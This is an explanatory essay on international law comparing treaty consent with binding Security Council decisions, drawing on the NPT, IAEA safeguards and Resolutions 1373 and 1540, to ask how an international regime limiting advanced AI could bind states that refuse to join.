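# Binding States That Refuse an AI Regime: Security Council Compulsion and Treaty Consent

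## How a treaty binds a state and how the Security Council does

Under international law, a state can come under a duty to limit a dangerous technology in two main ways. It can agree to a treaty, or the United Nations Security Council can order it to act. Arms control has mostly used treaties, which bind only the states that join them. The Security Council, a body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for international peace and security, can issue decisions that every UN member must carry out, including members that opposed them.

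The difference matters to anyone designing an AI regime, meaning an international agreement that limits or supervises advanced AI and has a body that checks compliance. Some states would probably refuse to join. Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for more than fifty years. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. A holdout state is one that never joined a regime, or has left it, and refuses its rules. The wider term "non-party" covers any state that a given treaty does not bind, whatever its attitude.

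### Treaties

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on treaties and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations register. Negotiators first agree on a text, which a conference can adopt by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption does not bind any state. Representatives then sign, but for most arms control treaties a signature is not yet consent. The state becomes a party when it ratifies, meaning that its government formally confirms that it accepts the treaty. A state that did not sign in time can accede later, with the same effect as ratifying. Between signing and ratifying, a state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith.

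Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state (a state that is not a party) without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a duty arises only if the parties intend it and the third state accepts it expressly and in writing. For a right, Article 36 presumes the third state's assent until it indicates otherwise. A group of states can therefore offer outsiders benefits by treaty quite easily, but cannot impose duties on them without their written acceptance.

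The one exception is that, under Article 38, a treaty rule can bind outsiders as customary law if states in general accept it as law. This tends to fail where it would be most useful. *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control*, a legal survey of the field, doubts that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons will ever become custom, since the states whose interests it most affects are unlikely to join. Armed pressure does not help either, because under Article 52 a treaty is void if it was obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. The article covers only force, not economic pressure.

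Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only on at least twelve months' notice. Drafters who want a treaty that is hard to leave could in principle omit the clause, though fewer states might then be willing to join.

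Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it once the withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not change any rights, obligations or legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty before then. Under Article 43, it also does not remove any duty the state has independently of the treaty. A state that cheated while it was a member therefore remains answerable for the cheating, but the treaty no longer requires it to refrain from the same conduct.

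The Vienna Convention applies only to treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them. It first came into force in 1980, so it does not formally govern the nuclear treaty of 1968, but lawyers apply its exit rules anyway as part of the general law of treaties. The convention would apply directly to a new AI regime, at least between states that are parties to both.

### The Security Council

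The Council's power also begins with consent. The United Nations Charter is a treaty, and in Article 25 the members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state gives that consent once, when it joins the UN, without knowing what the Council will later decide. The Charter has rules for suspending and expelling members but none for withdrawing, so it is harder to leave than an ordinary arms control treaty.

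The Council's coercive powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter, Articles 39 to 51. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that something threatens the peace or has already broken it, or that a state has committed aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion. In a 2004 resolution, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *United Nations Security Council* (2026), the Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat. It would need to make a similar finding about AI to act against a state over advanced AI.

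After the finding, the Council can either make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force and gives an open list of examples, including cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that Article 41 measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, so it does not have to try sanctions first. Article 40 lets the Council call on the parties to a crisis to take provisional steps while it deliberates. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of a book on the Council's law, finds that these steps can also be binding. In 1948, for instance, the Council ordered a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and later reminded the warring sides of their obligations.

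Courts have been reluctant to second-guess the Security Council's choice of measures. According to the same chapter, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council has wide discretion, because the choice "involves political evaluation of highly complex and dynamic situations". The Charter limits that discretion, and so, on a widely held view, do the few peremptory rules from which no state may depart. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters that are essentially internal to a state, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a government could not defeat a sanctions decision by arguing that what happens in its own data centers is a domestic matter.

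Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other agreement. If a state has promised in a trade agreement to keep supplying reactor parts to a neighbor, and the Council then orders an embargo on that neighbor, the state must stop supplying them despite the trade agreement. The Vienna Convention's rules on conflicting treaties are subject to Article 103.

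Some Security Council resolutions contain no binding decision, even on grave subjects, and the verb usually shows whether a provision is binding. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council "decides" that all states shall adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, though lawyers have disputed whether it may set general rules of this kind. In Resolution 1887 (2009), it only "calls upon" states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to join. "Calls upon" is normally an appeal, although the International Court of Justice has accepted that it can sometimes express a binding decision.

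Under Article 27 of the Charter, a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, but a vote against does. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This rule does not apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto measures against itself or an ally. The other members cannot remove the veto by amending the Charter, because an amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members.

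### What the NPT requires, and who checks

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose official text is available from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, shows in detail how a consent-based regime works. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that meet this definition are also the permanent members of the Council. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others get them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament. Because of the cut-off date, a country that armed itself later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

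The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the NPT and has its own founding statute, in force since 1957. Under the statute, reproduced in NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency applies safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material) to a state's activities at that state's request, or to an arrangement between states at the request of the parties. It must also observe the sovereign rights of states, and it has no general authority to enter a country and inspect it.

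Article III of the NPT requires a second act of consent. Each non-nuclear-weapon party must conclude its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, starting negotiations within a fixed period and bringing the agreement into force within eighteen months of that start. Years can pass between joining the treaty and accepting safeguards. Iran was a party when the NPT entered into force in March 1970, but the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* took effect only in May 1974.

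The agency negotiates these agreements from a standard model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). An agreement based on it covers all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful activities and gives the state a say even over which individual inspectors come. Under paragraph 26, the agreement lasts as long as the state is a party to the NPT. The safeguards exist only to verify the promises a state makes in the NPT, so they have no purpose once those promises end. But this lets a state that withdraws from the NPT end both the ban and the inspections with a single notice.

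There are exceptions to this. Under paragraph 24, older safeguards agreements may be suspended while the NPT agreement is in force, so they can revive when it lapses. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains that the IAEA also has agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan that cover only specified items and do not depend on the NPT. These agreements do not give inspectors access to the rest of a country's nuclear program.

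### The terms of leaving

Article X of the NPT gives each party the right, in exercising its national sovereignty, to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the Security Council, and the notice must state those events.

The formula was a compromise. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, trace it to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. Britain and the United States had wanted to list specific grounds for leaving, such as another party's violation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred general words because he held that any country may give up obligations that come to conflict with its supreme interests. The NPT's negotiators, Bunn and Timerbaev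 among them, kept the general words and added the requirements to notify the Council and state reasons. Brazil objected that the Council should have no role in the process of withdrawing from a treaty. The American delegate answered that a situation which could affect international peace should come before the Council.

Bunn and Timerbaev regard the right to withdraw as qualified and argue that the Council may judge a state's reasons, and may delay or even prevent its exit. The United States told a conference of the parties in 2005 that withdrawal was a sovereign right. On the wording of Article X alone, the departing state "decides", and nobody else has the power to reject its reasons. The notice period gives the Council time, but any power to stop the exit has to come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and Bunn and Timerbaev also rely on the Charter for that part of their argument.

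### Three kinds of refusal

A state can refuse a regime by never joining, by leaving, or by staying in without complying, and the law treats these very differently.

A treaty cannot directly bind a state that never joins it. It can only govern how its members deal with that state. NPT parties, for example, may not export nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to that material. On paper, the Security Council can bind such a state fully, because the Article 25 duty to carry out the Council's decisions depends only on UN membership.

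A state that withdraws from a treaty remains bound by it until the notice period ends. The state stays responsible afterwards for earlier violations, as the Security Council affirmed in resolution 1887, but the treaty does not bind its later conduct. The Council can act during or after the notice period, and could order the state to keep accepting inspectors after the agreement that admitted them has lapsed.

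The treaty is strongest on paper against a member that stays and cheats, because both the ban and the safeguards agreement still apply. But the ordinary legal remedy for breach fits arms control badly, because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other parties suspend or end the treaty in their relations with the violator, which would release the violator from the ban they want it to keep. The NPT system relies on reporting instead. As the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains, inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who reports to its 35-member Board of Governors, which reports to the Security Council. Under the IAEA statute the Board "shall" report, but under the model safeguards agreement it "may", and UNIDIR concludes that in practice the Board has discretion.

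Iran is the current example. The Board found it in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, while it was still a party. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that the agency stopped almost all safeguards work there after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance to a violator and call for the return of materials and equipment. The agency's General Conference, where every member has a vote, can suspend the violator's membership privileges. Harsher measures are up to the Council, which must make its own finding of a threat to the peace and avoid a veto by any of its five permanent members.

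An AI regime could face all three kinds of refusal, and the United States and China hold two of the five Security Council vetoes. Its designers could base it on Council orders, on free consent, on a treaty backed by Council decisions, or on a coalition that restricts outsiders without claiming to bind them. Which of these could reach the states that refuse?

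## The case for binding every state by Council decision, and the dispute over its legality

Of the four foundations, only Council compulsion could put a legal duty on a holdout state against its present will. The Council has given orders to individual states since the 1940s, but an AI regime would need a general resolution, one that sets rules for all states, has no time limit and does not concern any one conflict. The Council passed its first general resolution in 2001 and has passed only a handful since. None of them limits the weapons a state may possess, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows general resolutions at all.

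### The argument from the Charter

Defenders of general resolutions start from the consent every UN member gave in Article 25. A new decision binds each member immediately, without a signature or a vote in its parliament. Treaties take longer. When the Council ordered all states to cut off money to terrorists in September 2001, a UN convention on the same subject was nearly two years old but had only four parties, by Musmeci's count in *Taking Stock* (2023). It has since reached 188 parties, which Musmeci attributes to the Council's order.

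Musmeci reports that Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, welcomed the new method because the ordinary ways of making international law had fallen behind the world's urgent needs. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, argued on more legal grounds that the Council is responsible for keeping the peace and some threats to the peace are general, so it must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones. Talmon requires a genuine link between the measures and the maintenance of peace. Eric Rosand also defends general resolutions as innovative but lawful, although, as Musmeci notes, he admits that the support for them is mostly pragmatic.

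The Charter's wording gives some support to binding states by Council decision, since only Article 40 describes measures as provisional. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* concludes that the Council may impose permanent measures, and gives examples where it did so without the consent that international law normally requires. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council treated a commission's line as the final boundary between Iraq and Kuwait, over Iraq's initial objection. In 2007 it brought into force an agreement that Lebanon had signed but been unable to ratify, which set up a tribunal on the murder of a former Lebanese prime minister. These precedents are imperfect because Iraq later accepted the boundary, Lebanon's prime minister had asked for the decision, and neither case involved a rule for all states.

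The same reasoning applies to a state that quits a treaty. Loiselle (2013), in *The decline of consent in international law*, argues that the Council could reimpose the NPT's duties on a state that had left, as it tried to do with North Korea in resolution 1718. But Loiselle finds this unsettling, because the treaty itself gives states the right to leave.

Some arguments also favor general rules over orders aimed at one state. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007), a summary of a symposium paper, accepts that the Council has a stronger claim to enforce law than to make it. But it considers non-proliferation suitable for general rules, because the field is narrow and close to the Council's mandate, and because a uniform rule respects states' wish for formal equality. A holdout state may also find it easier to accept a rule that binds its rivals too.

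### Leaving the UN

Defenders also point to the Charter's lack of a withdrawal clause. Its drafters left one out on purpose, but their 1945 San Francisco conference also adopted a statement that the UN did not intend to compel a member to keep cooperating if exceptional circumstances made it feel it had to withdraw.

Only Indonesia has tried to leave the UN. In January 1965, during its armed confrontation with Malaysia, it told the Secretary-General that it was withdrawing in protest at Malaysia's seat on the Security Council. In September 1966, after a change of power in Jakarta, it announced by telegram that it would resume full cooperation. It did not reapply for membership, which would have required a Council recommendation and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's president proposed treating the absence as a break in cooperation rather than a withdrawal. Nobody objected,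 and Indonesia took its seat.

On this precedent, a state that announces it has left the UN remains a member and keeps its Article 25 duties. The precedent is weak, though, because the president's formula suited everyone and the Council had given Indonesia no order during its absence that could have tested the point. A government determined to stay out permanently could cite the 1945 statement with some force.

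It is less clear what such a government would gain by leaving. Sanctions work mainly by binding other members, which would still have to stop trading with it. Article 2(6) of the Charter also directs the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as peace requires. The departing state would also lose its vote and its chance of a Council seat. No member has tried to leave since 1966, not even those under heavy sanctions. The defenders are therefore roughly right that the UN is hard to leave, but the reasons are more practical than legal.

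### Orders, appeals and conflicting treaties

States have a duty under Article 25 only if the Council has made a decision. The leading authority on how to identify a decision is the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, a territory that South Africa had administered under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In resolution 276 (1970), the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and "called upon" all states to avoid dealings with it that were inconsistent with that finding.

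The Court held that these provisions were binding despite that verb, and even though the Council had not cited Chapter VII. It reasoned that Article 25 covers the Council's decisions in general, not only enforcement measures. Whether a text is a decision depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles the Council invoked and any other circumstances that show its legal effect. Judge Fitzmaurice argued in dissent that the Council could not abolish territorial rights, even under Chapter VII.

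Governments can disagree about whether a resolution is binding under the Namibia test, and they do. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in resolution 2728. The United States called the resolution non-binding, while *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) records that China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen affirmed that it was binding. Drafters who want to avoid such a dispute write "decides" and cite Chapter VII. In 2004 Brazil and Algeria thought resolution 1540 did not need the citation because Article 25 was enough, but Spain, one of the sponsors, wanted it because it made the text unequivocally binding.

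Libya tested the priority of Council decisions over other treaties after investigators identified two Libyan officials as suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender the two men. Libya relied on the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against civil aviation, which allows a state to prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. In March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice for an interim order barring any attempt to coerce it. Days after the hearings, the Council adopted resolution 748 under Chapter VII, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed a flight ban and an arms embargo.

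In two orders of 14 April 1992 the Court refused Libya's request. It found that both sides had to carry out resolution 748 and that, on a first view, Article 103 gave this duty priority over the Montreal Convention. The Court would therefore not now protect any rights Libya had held under the convention before the resolution. These were interim orders, and the parties dropped the case in 2003 without a final ruling. Libya kept the suspects for seven years. In 1998 the Organisation of African Unity declared that its members would stop applying the sanctions unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. Only after both had agreed did Libya hand the men over to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands.

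### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United States had prepared the text, and the Council held no open debate before adopting it.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 set out what "all States shall" do. Under paragraph 1, they must prevent the financing of terrorism, criminalize collecting or providing money for it, and freeze without delay the assets of people who commit terrorist acts or help with them. They must also stop anyone in their territory from providing funds or financial services to such people. Paragraph 2 goes beyond financing and requires that states not give terrorists active or passive support. States must also deny terrorists safe haven, stop them from using the state's territory against others, prosecute terrorism as a serious crime, assist each other's investigations,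 and control their borders and travel documents.

In paragraph 3 the Council instead used the words "calls upon" when it asked states to exchange information and to join the existing terrorism conventions, including the one on financing. It thus made much of the financing convention's content compulsory but left membership optional. In paragraph 6 it created a committee to monitor the resolution's implementation and asked states to report to the committee within 90 days. The sponsors left terrorism undefined because arguments over a definition had stalled treaty talks for years. This made the resolution quick to pass but left each government to decide whom the resolution covered.

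Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004. Shortly before, as RFE/RL reported at the time, Pakistan had admitted that the father of its nuclear weapons program was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. The binding part of the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) consists of its first five paragraphs:

- **Paragraph 1:** states must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.
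- **Paragraph 2:** they must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to assist or finance them.
- **Paragraph 3:** they must account for and secure weapons-related materials, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, transit and the related financing, with penalties for violations.
- **Paragraph 4:** a committee of the Council receives reports on implementation, at first for no more than two years.
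- **Paragraph 5:** none of these duties alters the rights and obligations of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or the role of the IAEA.

A note to the text defines a non-state actor as a person or entity that does not act under the lawful authority of any state. A government's own weapons program therefore falls outside paragraphs 1 and 2. Paragraph 3 covers government stocks, but only requires states to guard and account for them. Nothing in the resolution obliges India, Israel or Pakistan to disarm, admit inspectors or join the NPT. Paragraph 8 appeals to states to promote treaties, but only those "to which they are parties".

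Pakistan had a seat on the Council that year and voted in favor after three revisions of the draft. In the record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that legal obligations arose only from the five paragraphs beginning with "decides", which the sponsors had grouped together at Pakistan's request, and that there was no intention to make states join treaties. He shared the view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". He also said that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear assets, "much less inspections", and would continue to develop its arsenal.

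India, which had no seat on the Council, wrote to its president the day before the vote. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, supported the aim of keeping such weapons from terrorists but objected that the Council was increasingly assuming legislative and treaty-making powers. India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. It would also not accept outside norms on matters for its parliament, "whatever their source", if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty.

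India's refusal of treaty duties is consistent with ordinary treaty law, and resolution 1540 did not contradict it. The other reservation is much harder to reconcile with the Charter, since Article 25 has no exception for decisions that a member considers contrary to its interests. The letter cannot release India from a binding decision, but it does show how India would probably have treated a resolution that affected its arsenal.

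Spain conceded after the vote that Resolution 1540 would not cause states outside the treaties to join them. The resolution is therefore a good precedent for making every government police private actors, but a poor one for making a government give up its own capability. An AI resolution modelled on it could require states to license private laboratories, protect trained models from theft and control exports of advanced chips, but it would do nothing about a government that built a dangerous system itself.

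### Police or legislature

Critics of general resolutions hold that the Charter set up the Council to deal with particular crises. Matthew Happold, whose work Musmeci discusses, calls its role "essentially reactive" and reads the Charter as a constitution that assigns different tasks to different organs. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz argued that the Council may override states' rights only as far as enforcing the peace requires, and that this does not include making law. On this view, general rules belong in treaties or with the General Assembly, which Article 13 charges with encouraging the development of international law. Practice before 2001 mostly fits the critics' account. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that even the Council's boldest measures of the 1990s, such as administering territories and setting up war crimes tribunals, were responses to conflicts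 in particular places.

Against binding limits on weapons, the critics can also cite Article 26 of the Charter. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system of arms regulation "to be submitted to the Members", which suggests that the members then choose whether to accept them. The International Court of Justice also stated in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that no rules limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except those it has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

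Fry (2008) disputes this reading in *Dionysian Disarmament*, arguing that the Council can impose disarmament without the state's express consent because the Charter gives it such wide discretion in keeping the peace. Fry's argument seems stronger. The Nicaragua case involved no Council decision, and the Charter is itself a treaty that the state has accepted. Article 26 concerns a general system of arms regulation and does not mention Chapter VII. In 1991 the Council used Chapter VII to order Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. But that order applied only to Iraq, which had just invaded its neighbor and which formally accepted the terms.

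Under the Vienna Convention, the parties' later practice can help show what a treaty means, so what governments have said about the Council's power is relevant. Few governments objected in 2001, which Musmeci attributes to the shock of the attacks and the lack of any debate in advance. The 2004 draft was debated, and the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004) reported widespread support for its aim alongside doubts about the text. Indonesia and Iran argued that the Charter gave the Council no authority to legislate. Others agreed but accepted the resolution anyway. Algeria said at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) that the Charter "clearly" gave no such mandate but that the Council was acting in an exceptional manner, and then voted for the text. Switzerland would accept the Council legislating only in exceptional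 circumstances and to meet an urgent need.

Objections faded when the Council returned to terrorism. Between 2014 and 2019 it adopted four further general resolutions, mostly on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Resolution 2178 (2014) requires states to make such travel a crime. Musmeci finds that governments welcomed these resolutions and often sponsored them, although no treaty had covered the subject. According to *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, developing countries complained about the cost of new border technology during talks on another of the resolutions in 2017, but took the Council's power for granted.

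Musmeci thinks the critics' reading of the Charter was originally correct but that this practice now bears on how to read Article 41. One weakness of the evidence is that it comes from statements made in the Council, where most UN members have no seat. It also concerns terrorism, and Musmeci concludes that states are less willing to support general resolutions on other subjects.

Wang is more skeptical, arguing that the Council has no legislative power, has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade because of the reaction to Resolution 1540, and could not expand the practice now because international politics have changed. Two votes in 2024 fit that judgment. Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft on weapons of mass destruction in outer space, and a rival Russian draft then failed to get nine votes. Wang still treats the existing general resolutions as binding.

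If the critics are right, a general resolution is void whatever it contains, so this is the one legal objection that could defeat the whole approach. It has not defeated the resolutions on terrorism and weapons trafficking. States have carried those out for two decades, and even a scholar who denies that the Council can legislate accepts that they are binding. A resolution on a new subject would be open to the same objection. No court has a general power to strike down Council decisions, so the outcome would depend on whether enough governments complied.

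### How far a threat to the peace can stretch

Before September 2001, when the Council called terrorism a threat to the peace under Article 39, it meant particular events, such as the destruction of an airliner or the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. The preamble to *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001) applied the description to "any act of international terrorism". The finding on proliferation in resolution 1540 was just as abstract and named no state.

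Pakistan objected in the 2004 debate that the danger of terrorists acquiring such weapons was not imminent, which Musmeci reads as a denial that Article 39 applied. But the Charter does not use the word "imminent", and Pakistan voted for the resolution six days later. The Council has since moved further from armed conflict, and in 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to the peace. In 2020 it said only that the COVID-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, which carries no enforcement powers. COVID-19 was the larger emergency, and nothing in the law explains the difference, which Musmeci finds curious.

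Courts have set few limits on when the Council may act under Chapter VII. The UN tribunal for Rwanda held that the Council itself decides whether such action is justified. Talmon's test, which requires a genuine link to peace, would exclude a pretext but still leave the first judgment to the Council. The main limit is the need to win the Council's vote. In 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have treated climate change as a security issue. As in earlier debates on the subject, the argument was largely about whether the Council was the right place for it.

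Article 39 can therefore cover a whole category of danger, and advanced AI could be one if enough Council members voted to treat it that way. Resolution 1540 is narrow because that was what it took to get agreement, not because Article 39 required it. The Council found that proliferation as such was a threat, which includes proliferation to states, but the duties it imposed dealt mainly with private actors.

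### Limits, legitimacy and the courts

Article 24(2) requires the Council to act according to the UN's purposes and principles. Opinio Juris argues that, insofar as the Council makes law, it should respect the Charter's norms and peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and torture. These limits would restrict what a general resolution could contain but would not rule one out. A duty to inspect laboratories or register computing equipment would not come close to violating a peremptory norm.

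Self-defense is more likely to cause trouble, since a state ordered to give up a military technology could claim that it needs it to protect itself. The Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of Muslim-majority states, made that argument in the 1990s against the arms embargo on Bosnia and declared its members free to ignore it. But Article 51 preserves self-defense only until the Council has taken the measures necessary for peace. The organization itself accepted that the Council could impose the embargo on Bosnia by passing another resolution for that purpose.

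Another complaint is that fifteen states would legislate for 193. "Those who are bound should be heard," the Philippine ambassador said when the Council opened the draft of resolution 1540 to debate. More than a quarter of the UN's members had asked to speak. Nepal's delegate said the draft was close to a treaty by Council decree. The legal reply is that members agree in Article 24(1) of the UN Charter that the Council acts on their behalf. So the complaint does not make a resolution invalid, though it is a good reason for consultation. The sponsors took drafts to regional groups and accepted many changes, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

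Consultation does not deal with the veto. Akram told the Council that it could not enforce the obligations of its five nuclear-armed permanent members, because they could block any action. Britain answered that resolution 1540 applied to permanent members too. Both were correct, because a permanent member must obey a general resolution but can veto any penalty for disobeying it. The Council has also written exceptions for powerful states into its general rules. In resolution 1422 (2002), after pressure from the United States, it asked the International Criminal Court to refrain for a year from pursuing peacekeepers from countries outside the court's treaty. Wang counts this resolution among the Council's legislative acts, and it drew protests from Canada, South Africa, Brazil and many others. A regime that bound holdout states but left the permanent members unaccountable would meet the same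 resentment, and governments that resent a rule tend to apply it slowly.

Domestic and regional courts can also obstruct Council decisions. In October 2001 a Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets by regulation. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had never seen the evidence and had no effective way to contest it. The court reviewed only the EU's own regulation, under EU law, and said expressly that annulling it would not challenge the primacy of the Council's resolution in international law. Gordon's *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* therefore overstates what the court decided in *Kadi* when it takes European rulings of this sort as findings that some of the Council's enforcement actions are inconsistent with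 international law.

The effect was still considerable, because Council sanctions work only if governments apply them, and European governments could no longer be sure their courts would allow it. In 2006 the Council had set up an office to receive requests for removal from the list. In 2009, under pressure from states whose courts were raising such problems, it added an independent ombudsperson to review the requests.

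*Kadi* concerned sanctions on a named person, while most duties in a general resolution fall on governments. A similar lawsuit would become a risk when a government used the resolution against a particular person or company, for instance by freezing an engineer's bank account or seizing a company's chips. The resolution could survive such lawsuits if it gave those targeted a way to see the evidence and appeal.

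## The case for treaties that states join freely and may leave

A treaty avoids the dispute over whether the Security Council may legislate, because nobody doubts that a state can bind itself. Defenders of free consent also argue, with the NPT as their best example, that a right to leave makes governments more willing to join and to accept demanding rules, and that most states that stay out at first join later.

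### Why an exit might bring states in

A government that ratifies a treaty cannot know how its interests will change or how the other members will behave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, treats the exit clause as insurance against a treaty that turns out badly. An exit clause should therefore lead more governments to ratify, and it may let negotiators include deeper commitments than governments would accept if they could not leave. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a long notice period should also help, because each member knows that the others cannot leave immediately.

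The withdrawal clause of the 1963 test ban treaty was the model for Article X of the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev recall that American negotiators needed a right to withdraw to get the treaty through the Senate, because some senators might insist on freedom to resume testing above ground if China, which nobody expected to join, began doing so. China tested above ground in 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

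The NPT also limited the initial commitment to 25 years, after which a conference of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely and kept the right to withdraw.

Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew slowly and is now almost complete. The treaty needed 43 ratifications to enter into force in 1970. It now has 190 parties, or 191 counting North Korea. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling six nuclear weapons that it had built in secret. China and France joined in 1992. Brazil, which had objected to the Security Council's role in Article X, joined in 1998.

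These accessions are good evidence that holdout states can change their minds without being ordered to, but weaker evidence that the treaty changed them. France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states, so they gave up no weapons. South Africa did give up weapons, but by then the wars in Angola and Namibia no longer threatened it and white rule at home was ending. India, Israel and Pakistan, which would have to disarm to join, have still not joined. A treaty that relies on free consent seems to attract mostly states that have little to lose by joining, or that no longer have much to lose. It also took 24 years for all five nuclear-weapon states to join, and an AI regime is unlikely to have that long.

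Helfer warns that easy exit also lets members leave, or threaten to leave, whenever the rules become inconvenient, which gives the others less reason to invest in complying. Strict conditions on exit prevent this, but they may stop governments from agreeing to a treaty, or lead them to break it while staying in it. Helfer thinks the right balance depends on the number of parties, their relative power and the problem at hand. Arms control negotiators have usually sought this balance by requiring a departing state to explain why it is leaving.

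### Who judges the reasons for leaving

Gromyko wanted general wording in 1963 partly out of tact. The British and American draft had listed nuclear tests by a state outside the treaty as a ground for leaving. Everyone would have taken that to mean China, and Gromyko did not want to suggest that the parties had China's future conduct in mind. The draft would also have let a party that wished to leave call a conference of all the members to "assess the significance of the situation", but the final text omitted this provision.

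At the end of the NPT talks in March 1968, the Soviet delegate Roshchin defended the new duties of a withdrawing state to give its reasons and notify the Security Council. He argued that the Council would do its work better if it heard the reasons directly from the departing state, and that the other parties should also get their explanation from that state. Bunn and Timerbaev add that three months' notice would give Council members time to consult, find out what the exit would lead to and negotiate a resolution.

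All of this concerns informing the Council and giving it time to act. Bunn and Timerbaev go further and argue that if the treaty sets a standard for withdrawal and makes the departing state describe how it meets that standard, others must be able to judge the answer. They cite Egypt, which told the Geneva talks that withdrawal should not be an "absolute discretionary power" but should depend on a breach of the treaty or on a third state's supplying nuclear weapons. But their own note dates that statement to March 1966, about two years before delegates debated the final text, which contains neither of Egypt's tests.

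Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, reads Article X the other way. He cites the words "if it decides" and the rule that the notice need list only the events that the departing state itself "regards" as a threat to its supreme interests. On this reading, the only limit is good faith, which means the state's reasons must be sincere and not a pretext. A faulty notice would not cancel the exit, though the state might owe some reparation for the fault.

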